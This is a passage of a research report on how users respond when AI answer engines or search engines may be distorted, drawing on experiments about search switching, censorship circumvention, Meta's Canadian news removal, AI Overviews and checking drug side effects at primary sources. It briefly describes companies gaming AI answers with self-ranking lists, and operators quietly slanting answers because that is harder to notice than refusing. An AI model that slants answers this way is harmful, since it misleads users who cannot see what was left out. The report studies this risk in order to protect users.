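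Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that by June, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers, though it is unclear whether Germain's test influenced this. Ray kept measuring the commercial version of the trick, in which a company publishes a list of the best products and puts its own first. In October, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Overviews were citing such lists 38% less, and that 83% of the AI answers using them left out the company that had ranked itself first.

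## Whether people switch once they have reason to

A warning about an answer engine helps its users only if they then go elsewhere, at least for the questions it concerns. Google has long argued that competition is "only a click away" and that its market share reflects the quality of its product, as Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. If that is right, an engine known to distort its answers should lose users quickly, because rivals are free and available in the same browser.

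Critics accept that switching takes little effort but doubt that people do it. Omidyar Network (2020), a philanthropic organization, argued that defaults are barriers to entry because people tend to keep the browser, search box and search engine that came with their device. Google spends $26 billion a year on being the default, which suggests that defaults matter. A simpler possible explanation is that people stay because they don't want what the alternative offers. If defaults alone hold people back, asking them to choose should lead many to switch, but if they don't want the alternative, neither a choice nor free access will do much.

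### Choosing without having tried

Allcott and colleagues tested this on US desktop users in the spring of 2024. They recruited people through an online survey panel, had them install a browser extension that logged their searches, and analyzed the 1,461 who kept it for two months. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to one of four groups:

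| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share while payments ran | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change bookmarks | no payment | about 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which engine they wanted as default and helped them set it | no payment | 2.5% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 73% | about 40% |
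| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 60% | 22% |

The shares count everyone in each group, including people who refused the money.

When asked to choose a search engine, hardly any Google users switched to Bing, so few had been using Google only because it was the default. The default mattered more for Bing users, 14% of whom moved to Google when asked. Using Bing changed the minds of some people who had avoided it without knowing much about it. Of those paid $10 to switch, a third kept Bing when they were free to go back. In an exit survey, 66% of the people who had chosen to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

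The default-change group had a much shorter trial than the switch-bonus group but kept Bing more often, because nobody asked its members to choose again. Of those still on Bing when surveyed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. In the researchers' model, 34% of users are permanently inattentive and keep whatever engine they have, even if they would strongly prefer another. Some of those people might not leave a compromised engine even after reading a warning and believing it.

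Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right. The estimated cost of switching is negligible, as Google maintains, and most people do prefer Google. But inattention and mistaken beliefs about Bing also raise Google's share. Without them, the researchers estimate, Bing's share of desktop search would rise from 11% to 24%.

The sample was younger, richer and better educated than the US population, and the experiment compared two search engines, not two answer engines. It also measured whether people changed their habits, and checking one doubtful answer takes much less effort than that. Still, very few participants regularly used a second engine, as only 6.6% did more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default.

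The same thing happened when the alternative differed far more from what people already had. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. They set aside the 331 who already used software to get round China's internet controls, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool of this kind, which took less than a minute to set up.

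Only 55% of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it. The others had not simply overlooked the offer, since 86% of the students who won a video streaming subscription, announced in the same way, activated it within a week. Students who actively used the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mostly Google, YouTube and social networks, but fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news sites.

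Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students for four months. For the first two months they sent newsletters describing blocked news sites and how differently these covered sensitive events. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading. They then gave students four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that could be found on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students began reading the site and kept reading it after the quizzes stopped in March 2016, until the study ended thirteen months later. The lasting increase averaged 3.4 minutes a week across everyone given both the tool and the encouragement. For comparison, Chen and Yang note that paying US subscribers spent only about 13 minutes a week on the paper's website. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

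Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look." His experiment suggests that telling them is not enough, because the newsletters already did that. Students changed their habits once the quizzes got them to open the site and read it. The quizzes always followed the newsletters, so the experiment can't show whether quizzes alone would have worked. Encouraged students also came to trust foreign news outlets more, much as the Google users came to think better of Bing.

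Allcott and colleagues simulated a remedy for search based on this, in which every browser starts with Bing and offers a choice of engine some time later. In the simulation, Google's share fell by 15 percentage points, with almost no overall loss to users. A choice screen shown when someone first installs Google's Chrome browser raised Bing's share by only 1.3 points. A similar delayed choice for answer engines would give people some experience of a second engine before they had any reason to doubt the first.

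### When something disappears

Losing access to a service can also give people that experience. On September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) tracked its users through posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people in their sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% kept posting. They could now do so only through a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes traffic through a computer abroad. In a single day, one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

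A VPN that gives people access to Instagram also gives them access to everything else the government blocks. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day Instagram was blocked, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose steeply, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Most of the new Twitter users had not come for politics. Nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people trying to resume a habit the block interrupted also find other forbidden material. The protests probably don't explain the increase, since Twitter use hadn't risen in the days before the block and did not jump in Hong Kong.

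As the Open Technology Fund notes, these people could have installed a VPN at any time but did so only after losing Instagram. Similarly, on a smaller scale, students in Chen and Yang's experiment who realized in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* spent significantly more time reading it. A crisis may have a similar effect. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* that the pandemic also led people to bypass the controls.

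But nearly half of the Instagram users in the sample stopped posting. Those who kept posting had received more likes and comments before the block, so they had more to lose. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects only where the loss is sudden, good substitutes are lacking, and people face little risk of punishment.

Far fewer people reacted in Canada, where news disappeared from Facebook and Instagram just as suddenly. Meta removed it in August 2023 because a new law required the company to negotiate payments to news organizations. The removal was national news, and the prime minister publicly urged Meta to reverse it. Yet a year later, only 22% of Canadians knew about it, and 70% of Facebook users said they still used the site for news, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024). Awareness was still low in 2026, when Lavigne, Park and colleagues reported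 in *The News Canadians Actually See* that 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users knew that news outlets could not publish there.

Sources disagree on whether Canadians went elsewhere. The observatory found no sign that they did. Likes, comments and shares on Canadian outlets' posts fell by 43% across five social networks, and the three that Meta doesn't own gained very little. But those figures don't include people who started going directly to a newspaper's website, and the blog Pixel Envy criticized the report for leaving out how news websites and apps had fared. The Fix's *Canadian publishers are still adapting two years after Meta's news ban* (2025) reports that some large outlets gained subscribers and app downloads, while small local ones suffered most.

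The 2026 survey helps reconcile the two. Among Facebook and Instagram users who knew about the removal, 45% said they had started visiting news websites directly and 36% said they now used a news app. Only 22% had changed nothing. If the 45% holds for Facebook users alone, about 18% of all Facebook users (0.41 × 0.45) both knew about the removal and started going directly to news sites. This figure may overstate the removal's effect, because the answers are self-reported and people who knew about the removal probably already followed the news more closely.

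A sudden loss leads people to switch only if they notice it and miss what they lost. Instagram users in China could no longer reach the service at all, whereas Canadians' Facebook feeds were as full as ever. Some news also remained on Facebook as screenshots, which tripled in political groups within four months. Many Canadians had never looked for news on Facebook and had just come across it among other posts. The news removal was still in place in November 2026, when *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) reported preliminary talks about ending it.

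### When quality declines

If people can overlook the removal of nearly all news from a site they use every day, a partial decline should be even easier to miss. For example, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to news posts on Facebook in the United States fell much more than Americans' interest in news, which dropped 7% to 10%. Facebook's user numbers kept growing, and a larger share of Americans said they used it for news in 2025 than in 2021.

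Allcott and colleagues directly tested how people respond when a search engine gets worse. For half of the people offered $10 to use Bing, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page, so that the worst came first. Users noticed the decline, clicking the top result on about 8% of searches instead of 24% and rating Bing's quality lower than other participants did. But when they chose an engine after two weeks, the reversal reduced Bing's share by only 3.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect could have been as large as 9 points, which would be substantial given that only about a third of those who switched stayed with Bing anyway.

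These people were newcomers to Bing and had expected it to be poor, so they may have tolerated bad results that longtime users would not. But evidence from Google also suggests that users tolerate worse results. In the antitrust case against Google, a US court cited the company's internal experiments suggesting that a significant drop in the quality of its search would not cost it much revenue.

The Chinese government may have understood the difference between sudden and gradual disruption. Hobbs and Roberts note that it slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright, which may have led people to stop using the service without giving them a sudden reason to get a VPN.

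No experiment has compared how similar people respond to sudden and gradual losses. The cases differ in country, product and what people stood to lose, so the pattern is only a plausible interpretation of them. They do give fairly good evidence that people tend not to switch unless a loss interrupts something they were trying to do.

### What a manipulated answer engine would look like to its users

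A manipulated engine would keep replying as quickly and fluently as before. Its users would have less to notice than the people with reversed search results, who could at least see that the top links were bad. If the engine left out a fact, such as the internet provider's fine, users would see no gap to fill.

This gives an operator a reason to slant answers rather than refuse to answer. If an engine refused to discuss the provider at all, many people would go straight to a search engine. The clumsiest manipulations, such as Grok's sudden references to South Africa, are also easy to notice, so they are more likely to drive people away.

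Publicity could expose a hidden manipulation, but if it reached and moved people at the same rates as in the Canadian case, fewer than one in five would change where they looked for information. A scandal about false medical answers might well prompt more people to switch than one about missing news, since 31% of Canadians say they actively avoid news anyway.

Even if a popular answer engine suddenly became unavailable, its users might not learn much about other ways to find information. Instagram had no good substitute in China, so when the government blocked it, people had to get a VPN, which also let them reach other blocked sites. ChatGPT does have substitutes, such as Gemini, so its users would probably switch to another answer engine rather than go to a publisher or a library.

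Using a compromised answer engine differs from living under state censorship in several ways, not all of which favor the user. Leaving an answer engine is much easier, since it requires no VPN and carries no risk of punishment. But Chen and Yang removed most of the barriers to getting around censorship, and few students went to read the news, so easy access alone can't be relied on to do much. Users of an answer engine have also asked a question, whereas the students had not gone looking for foreign news. Those users should therefore be more willing to look further if they realize that the answer was deficient.

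When Chen and Yang asked half of the students directly, about 69% said they did not completely trust China's central government, and most had heard of tools for getting round censorship. Even so, the students mostly did not read the foreign press. Users who believe their AI answer engine is neutral have less reason for suspicion, so they will probably look elsewhere even less.

The largest difference is that China's government controls the domestic press as well as information crossing the border, while a company that distorts its answers in a democracy has competitors and journalists who are free to expose it and have good reason to. A rival can advertise its own engine as honest and pay people to try it. A payment of $10 persuaded 58% of Google users to try a rival engine. Competitors and journalists offer much less protection if several companies are compromised at once, or if the rival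 draws on the same index.

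## Traditional web search

People who doubt an answer engine mostly turn to ordinary web search, as participants did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Web search leads to publishers' own pages, but many search engines that look like competitors draw on the same index.

### How a page reaches the reader

Suppose the regulator in the earlier example has published its decision to fine the internet provider. The page must pass four stages before a customer can find it through a search engine, and the search company or one of its models can change the outcome at each stage.

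A search engine can search a page's text only after its crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more, has reached the page. A regulator's website, for example, can block crawlers, deliberately or by a mistake in its settings, and the search company decides how often its crawler returns. If the crawler last visited in February, it won't have picked up a fine the regulator posted in March.

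The company then adds the page to its index, along with data about the page. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, lists some of the data Google keeps: when it first saw the address, when it last crawled it, which pages it considers duplicates, and a spam score. A wrong spam score could push the regulator's page far down the results. If the system mistook the page for a duplicate of a press report, users might see only the report.

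A search engine may correct or expand a query before ranking the matching pages. It ranks them using the words on each page, the links to it and what earlier users clicked. One of the Google ranking models named in the judgment, RankEmbed, uses deep learning, the family of methods behind language models. People who switch from Gemini to Google's links therefore still depend on AI to choose the pages, but not to write the answer. A search company could also protect an advertiser by ranking pages that criticize it lower, and users would see no sign of this.

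The last stage is the results page, where the company decides how much space to give advertisements, maps and its own summaries. Even if the regulator's page ranks first among the links, it may appear below an AI Overview that leaves out the fine.

An answer engine that searches the web also depends on the first three stages. Gemini's replies and Google's links often use different sources, but neither will include a page that Google's crawler never reached.

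### How far a ranked list can mislead

People seldom click far down a list of search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) hid the AI Overview at the top of Google's page and found that the first result drew 0.23 clicks per search, the second 0.09 and the third 0.05. Whoever controls the order of results therefore has a lot of influence over which pages people visit.

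In *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), Epstein and Robertson measured how search rankings influence voters. They ran five experiments with more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India, who researched two candidates on a mock search engine. Participants could all open the same pages, but some saw the pages favorable to one candidate first and others saw them last. Biased rankings raised the number of people who preferred the promoted candidate by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

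Warnings only partly reduced the effect. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,600 people from 39 countries and found a shift of 39%. If 50 people in 100 preferred a candidate beforehand, about 70 did afterwards. An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 14%. Only alternating the pages for each candidate eliminated it.

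These estimates are probably too high for everyday searches. Many participants were judging foreign politicians they knew almost nothing about, and they had no friends, newspapers or second search engine to consult. A customer who has had eleven outages would be harder to persuade that the provider is reliable.

A single answer can have a similar effect. In *The answer bot effect* (2022), Epstein, Lee and colleagues found that a biased answer box above the results shifted preferences by up to 38.6%, and that people with an answer box searched for less time and clicked fewer results. There is no evidence in these figures that people resist a biased list much better than a biased answer. The list's advantage is that it still includes the opposing pages. In the 2017 experiments, people who saw an alert spent more time on lower-ranked results, which they could not have done with only a paragraph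 of text.

It is also harder to hide a fact in a list of search results. An answer engine can hide a regulator's fine by leaving out one sentence, but a search company would have to push down the regulator's decision, the newspaper reports and the complaints on customer forums. If the reader then added the word "fine" to the query, the company would have to manipulate the new results as well. However, the reader has to be somewhat suspicious to search again, and a reader who clicks only the first result gains little from the rest.

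### Who owns the indexes

A large index is expensive to build and keep fresh, so most search engines rent one. Five indexes stand out for people who search in English or another Western European language:

| Index | Who runs it | Other search engines that draw on it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | Startpage, Kagi (in part) |
| Bing | Microsoft | DuckDuckGo, Yahoo, Ecosia and Qwant (in part) |
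| Brave | Brave, a US browser company | Mainly AI products |
| Mojeek | A small British company of the same name | Few |
| Staan | A joint venture of Ecosia (Germany) and Qwant (France) | Ecosia, Qwant |

Search indexes differ enormously in size. A Google vice-president testified in the antitrust case that the company's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy center, says it is at least ten times the size of its nearest rival. Brave (2026) says its own index has 40 billion pages, and Mojeek's has several billion. Staan, the newest, began serving French results in 2025, with German planned next. It is meant to make Ecosia and Qwant less dependent on American suppliers.

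Brave counts only three indexes "at scale in the West": its own, Google's and Bing's. Brave sells access to its index, so it has an interest in making the alternatives look scarce, but the sizes support the distinction between these three and the rest. A small index may cover a well-known subject well enough but lack the one page that records a regional provider's fine. It may also be out of date. Brave adds or refreshes more than 100 million pages a day, and at that rate would need about 400 days to go through all 40 billion pages in its index once.

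When a search engine licenses its index from another, the shared-error rate, c, rises. DuckDuckGo gets most of its ordinary links from Bing, so it offers little independent check on a Bing result. Google and Brave are a much better pair because each crawls and ranks pages itself, but separate indexes don't protect people against pages planted on the open web.

Search engines that rent another company's results can also lose access to them. In August 2025 Microsoft closed the interface that sold Bing's results to outside developers, and pointed them to a service that supplies search results to AI agents. Large partners such as DuckDuckGo kept their access under separate contracts, but a new search engine could no longer start by renting from Bing in the same way. A few months later Google sued SerpApi, which copies and resells Google's results. Brave has gained from both events. It reports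 that it now supplies search data to most of the ten leading language models, and that some of them use no other index. Users who check one of those models' answers on Brave's own search engine would be searching the same index again, probably without knowing it.

Some websites let only one search company crawl them. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit, which had signed a licensing deal with Google worth millions of dollars, blocked the other crawlers. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reports that Bing, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek could still show older Reddit pages but none from the previous week, while Kagi could show recent ones because it bought results from Google. Such deals can change, but while one lasts, independent engines lose pages such as those where customers complain about their internet provider.

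### Orders to share Google's data

Courts and regulators have tried to strengthen rival search engines. In the US case, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. His final judgment of December 2025 orders Google to help "qualified competitors".

Google has to share data with competitors at marginal cost. For every page in its index, they would get the address, crawl dates, spam score and a note of any duplicates. They would also get some of the user-behavior data that Google uses to build its ranking models. A rival would learn from the index data which pages exist, but would still have to download and rank them itself. The plaintiffs had asked for more, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute warned that narrowing their proposals could make the sharing ineffective.

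Google also has to license its ranked results to those competitors for five years. A competitor may use them for at most 40% of its US queries in the first year, and the cap then falls to push the competitor to build its own index. The license covers only queries from human users and excludes "synthetic" ones, so it seems to rule out searches an answer engine composes itself.

If Google were compromised, licensing its results would carry any slant in its ranking into a rival's pages. A list of addresses would help the rival find pages it had missed and let it do its own ranking, but a rival that used Google's spam scores would also adopt Google's mistakes.

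Neither remedy was close to taking effect in the spring of 2026. Google appealed in January and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing in the meantime. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he refused in May because the sharing was still months away. Google will get 45 days' notice before any rival receives access, so that it can ask again. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* (2026) quotes Mehta describing the license terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of qualified competitors as "far from established". The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still negotiating the legal protection of staff on the committee that oversees the order.

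Both sides have appealed, which could strengthen the order or end it. The government wants a ban on Google's revenue-sharing payments to Apple and others, which Mehta allowed to continue, while Google wants the whole verdict overturned. They jointly asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

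In a separate order on July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must share search data with smaller search engines and AI chatbots in Europe. It issued the order under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Google's previous method of protecting privacy discarded almost every rare search. Small engines most need help with these searches because they see few of them. Under the new rules, most rare searches stay in the data after Google removes identifying details such as usernames and IP addresses. Google has appealed against this order too. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's objection that the data would not be anonymous enough.

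### An experiment with and without AI Overviews

Most people who want ordinary links will look for them on Google, where an AI Overview often comes first. People in the Pew panel clicked less when an Overview appeared, but the study did not show that the Overview was the cause. Agarwal and Sen tested whether it was by removing Overviews for randomly chosen users.

The researchers recruited US desktop users in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the experiment. All 1,065 relied mainly on Google, used Chrome as their only browser and had a recent history of ordinary browsing. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 participants, but they had calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

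Each participant installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of three groups and recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. For the remaining 295, it redirected every search to AI Mode.

About 41% of searches in the first two arms triggered an Overview. On those searches, PPC Land reports, people who saw the Overview made an average of 0.37 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other websites), compared with 0.62 for people whose Overview the extension had hidden. The Overview thus cut organic clicks by 39.8% and raised the share of searches without one from 54% to 73%, a 34.5% increase based on unrounded figures. When a search triggered no Overview, people in the two arms behaved alike, which is strong evidence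 that the Overview caused the difference. Neither the number of searches nor clicks on advertisements changed measurably.

After two weeks, the researchers swapped the two arms. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that clicks rose again when the Overviews disappeared.

Google has said that the clicks people make after seeing an Overview are of higher quality. The experiment found no sign of this. When the Overview was hidden, people were no more likely to return quickly to the results from the pages they opened, and they stayed on those pages about as long. Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where 87% of them appeared. Those lower down had no measurable effect, but Google chose the positions, so the searches may have differed.

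Users did not report that the Overviews made searching any better. In a survey at the end, both arms rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5 and gave nearly identical ratings for the quality of information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal told Seufert that people may have forgotten small gains in convenience by then. The survey also measured only how people felt about their searches. Nobody tested which arm was better informed, which matters more to anyone worried about distorted answers.

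More than 95% of people in both arms said they noticed no change to their search page or were not sure. Google shows no Overview on most searches, so a page without one would have looked normal. This makes the comparison more reliable, because people who don't know what has changed can't adjust their behavior to suit the researchers. It also suggests that people can go without Overviews for at least two weeks and not miss them, so a warning to skip them during a scandal would be easy for users to follow.

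When the most prominent item was removed from four in ten searches, almost nobody could say that it was gone. People would probably be no better at noticing if a search company quietly removed a critical newspaper from its results.

People did notice AI Mode, and many uninstalled the extension or found a way round it. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control arm did on the five-point scale, and information quality 1.15 points lower. The true gap is probably larger, since the people who disliked AI Mode most had presumably left. Clicks to other websites fell to 0.36 per search, compared with 0.53 in the control arm, even though the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as a single search.

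Because so many people dropped out, Agarwal and Sen treat this arm as exploratory. The extension sent participants to AI Mode for every search, including the 18% of searches meant only to reach a particular website, whereas AI Mode's billion monthly users can mostly choose when to use it. The participants' reaction is therefore weak evidence of how much people like AI Mode when they have a choice, but it fits the evidence from China and Canada that people try to avoid changes that interrupt what they are doing.

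### Getting only links

The participants who avoided AI Mode used other extensions, which add "udm=14" to the address of a Google search. Google then returns a plain page of web links with no AI Overview. People can get the same page by choosing the "Web" filter, which Google introduced in May 2024, from the menu above the results. Some browsers also let users set a search address containing the code as their default.

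Google can withdraw this option, as it did in September 2025 with a similar code, "num=100", which showed a hundred results on one page when added to the address. That change disrupted many tools that relied on the code. DuckDuckGo and Brave let users turn off AI answers in the settings, but the companies could remove those settings too. The US order could eventually make links-only search more dependable, since a qualified competitor could build a links-only page from licensed Google results, within the cap.

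Extensions also carry a risk, because one that can edit a results page can remove links or change their order. In experiments, Agarwal and Sen deleted Overviews without users noticing, and Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of the results, both with extensions that people had willingly installed. Agarwal and Sen's extension had passed Google's review for the Chrome Web Store. Choosing the "Web" filter by hand is slower, but it puts no other company or programmer between the user and the results.

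A links-only page does not change the index or the ranking, so if Google were hiding the regulator's decision, the user would need a search engine with its own index.

### Machine-written pages

Language models now write many of the pages that search engines list, so even a traditional search can lead to machine-written text. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, reported in October 2025 that an AI detector classed about half of newly published English-language articles as machine-written, but only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search. The 14% figure is more than a year old, and the share may well have risen. In 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos found a similar share, 16%, among the sources that answer engines cite, although the two studies used different detectors and examined different kinds of page.

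If each of ten results had a 14% chance of being machine-written, independently of the others, about 78% of results pages would contain at least one machine-written result (1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78). In practice, machine-written results are probably common for some subjects, such as product advice, and rare for others.

A machine-written web page may not be an independent check on an answer engine. A website owner might ask ChatGPT whether a provider is reliable and publish the reply under a human name. A reader who doubts ChatGPT's answer might then find the page through Google and take it as confirmation. The two channels often share errors in this way, even though they have different owners and indexes, and nothing on the page shows that ChatGPT wrote it.

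Detectors of AI-written text are of limited help to readers. They misclassify some pages, and even a correct label would not identify which model wrote the text or where its claims came from. Readers can avoid most AI-written pages by adding "before:2022" to a Google search, which limits the results to pages that Google dates before that year. This works for older information, such as a company's history or the text of an old law, but not for recent events, such as whether a regulator fined an internet provider last March.

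## Going directly to publishers, reference works and records

Readers who know where a fact is recorded can look it up there without using a search company. Someone who suspects that a regulator fined their internet provider can type in the regulator's web address and look through its decisions. No ranking system chooses the page, and no language model writes the answer. But readers have to do work that the answer engine would have done. They must know the source exists, know its address, have access to it, find the right passage and understand it.

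All five conditions have to hold, so even modest risks of failure add up. If a reader had an 80% chance of meeting each one, given the ones before it, the chance of reaching a working channel, r, would be only 33% (0.8⁵). The shared-error rate, c, should be low, though, because official records seldom contain an answer engine's distortions. With r at 0.33, c at 0.05 and the other invented values from the first illustration, about one user in 27 would be corrected, compared with one in 13 in that illustration. A very reliable source can therefore correct fewer people than a mediocre one that is easier to use.

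### Checking a drug's side effects

Suppose an answer engine tells someone that semaglutide, the drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, has no known link to loss of sight. The person vaguely remembers a news story about an eye condition and decides to check. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, runs the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a public database of suspected side effects reported by drug companies, health workers and patients.

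| What the reader needs | Asking an answer engine | Using the FDA's database |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the source exists | None | Knowing that the FDA publishes such reports |
| The address | Opening the app | Opening the FDA's site and going down five levels of menus |
| Permission to enter | Free, for most questions | Free |
| The right passage | Typing the question | Launching the database, searching for the drug and picking out the condition by its medical name |
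| Understanding | Reading a paragraph | Knowing what a count of reports can and can't show |

Using the database takes nine actions by this count, compared with one typed question for the answer engine. A reader who happens to start from the site's Safety menu needs only six. Comparing different kinds of product used to be harder, because the FDA kept several separate databases until it launched the single system in early 2026.

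After all nine actions, the reader has a count of reports, which doesn't answer the question. The FDA warns that some reports are duplicates or incomplete, that nobody has verified them, and that the drug may not have caused the problem. Nobody can work out how common a side effect is from the reports without also knowing how many people took the drug and how many cases went unreported. The Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025) records 28 Danish reports of the eye condition, known as NAION, among semaglutide patients by the end of May 2025. The first reports, in 2024, alerted the agency, but two studies using Danish health registers led it to press for a European review.

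Misreading a count of adverse event reports could leave someone worse informed than before. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, predicts more claims of vaccine injury, with or without evidence that a vaccine was the cause, now that the reports are easier to reach.

A reader who went to the European Medicines Agency instead would find the answer in a headline. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reports the result of the review and advises patients to stop the drug if the condition occurs. In European drug information, "very rare" means fewer than one patient in 10,000. Knowing which source to check therefore matters more here than skill with databases, and people new to a subject are the least likely to know.

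Official sources can also disagree, or change at different times. The UK regulator, MHRA (2026), updated its product information about NAION on February 5, 2026, eight months after the European committee reached its conclusion. In *While Rybelsus Pills Are Being Replaced With Pills Called Ozempic*, a post on a drug-injury blog, Lamb wrote that the US label for semaglutide pills still had no NAION warning in January 2026. Someone who checked only that label might have concluded that the answer engine was right.

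Technical language is another obstacle. The Australian regulator, the TGA, puts its warning in section 4.8 of the product information and uses the term "GLP-1 RAs", so readers have to know that semaglutide is one of these drugs to see that the warning applies to it.

Reference works shorten the process. Wikipedia's readership is falling, but it is free, it has one address for every subject, and its footnotes lead to sources a reader might not have known about. Its volunteer editors also choose and reword material, so a careful reader still has to follow the footnotes.

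### What a direct visit removes and what it keeps

When people go directly to a source, the answer engine no longer chooses the queries, pages, passages or wording. A customer who opens the regulator's decision sees the fine and the reasons for it in the regulator's own words. But people may still use Google to get there. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 18% of searches were attempts to reach a particular website, and a search company could send people making such searches to the wrong page. Typing the address or using a bookmark avoids this risk.

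Readers who go directly to a source are still exposed to its errors and biases. A newspaper that depends on the provider's advertising might not report the fine. But a faulty source normally misleads people only about the subjects it covers, whereas a compromised answer engine could distort almost any subject. Someone would have to influence the regulator and each newspaper separately to hide the fine from everyone who visits sources directly.

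The source may also use AI itself. AEMS includes AI tools that black out personal details and digitize reports, so their mistakes could alter or hide details before the public sees the reports. Publishers have also begun to put AI answers on their own sites.

### An AI answer on a newspaper's own site

*The Washington Post* tested such a feature before launching it to the public. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analyzed the records of 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's search box between October 1 and November 7, 2024. The newspaper randomly assigned each reader to one of two groups at their first search. One group of 26,639 saw ordinary search results, and the other 10,922 saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles.

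The researchers sorted the archive into 58 topics and measured breadth by the effective number of topics, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of reading devoted to topic i. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics scores 4, while someone who devotes 70% to one topic and 10% to each of three others scores about 2.6.

| Articles opened | Ordinary results | AI answer above results |
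|---|---|---|
| Searches per reader | 1.75 | 2.26 |
| Articles opened per search | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Articles opened per reader | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 4.61 |
| Effective number of topics, whole group | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| Whole group's reading on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 38.2% |

People opened fewer articles after each search but searched more often, so they opened slightly more articles overall. The average reader's range of topics did not measurably change. Across the whole group, reading spread over slightly more topics and moved away from the most popular ones. An AI answer on a publisher's site can therefore slightly widen the range of articles people collectively read.

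The effect looks much larger when Lee and colleagues also count the AI answers that appeared on readers' screens. The average reader's effective number of topics rises from 4.58 to 5.55, and total "information consumption" rises by 82%. But this measure counts an answer about the same as a full article, and it can't show whether anyone read either. Measured in words, the increase was only 14%. The answers added 126 words per reader, compared with 1,827 in the articles they opened. Readers also spent 58% longer on search pages, so many of them probably read at least part of the answers.

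These results are much better for publishers than Agarwal and Sen's finding that Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to other websites by about 40%. A likely reason is that a follow-up search on the newspaper's site leads to more of its own articles, while a follow-up search on Google may lead to another Overview. About 21% of searches ended the visit in both of the newspaper's groups.

The experiment's main weakness is that it measured topics rather than accuracy. Readers could see answers on a wide range of subjects and still get a slanted account of each one, and Lee and colleagues warn that AI summaries may leave out qualifications or obscure disagreement. The newspaper that ran the experiment also did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers. The two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for those differences barely changed the results. The experiment also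 took place around a presidential election, when news reading is unusual.

Someone who goes to a newspaper to avoid ChatGPT may first see another AI-written answer. If the newspaper's model also comes from OpenAI, it could repeat the distortion. The articles are still available, however, and readers who saw an AI answer opened an ordinary result after 32% of searches and a cited article after another 14%.

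### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

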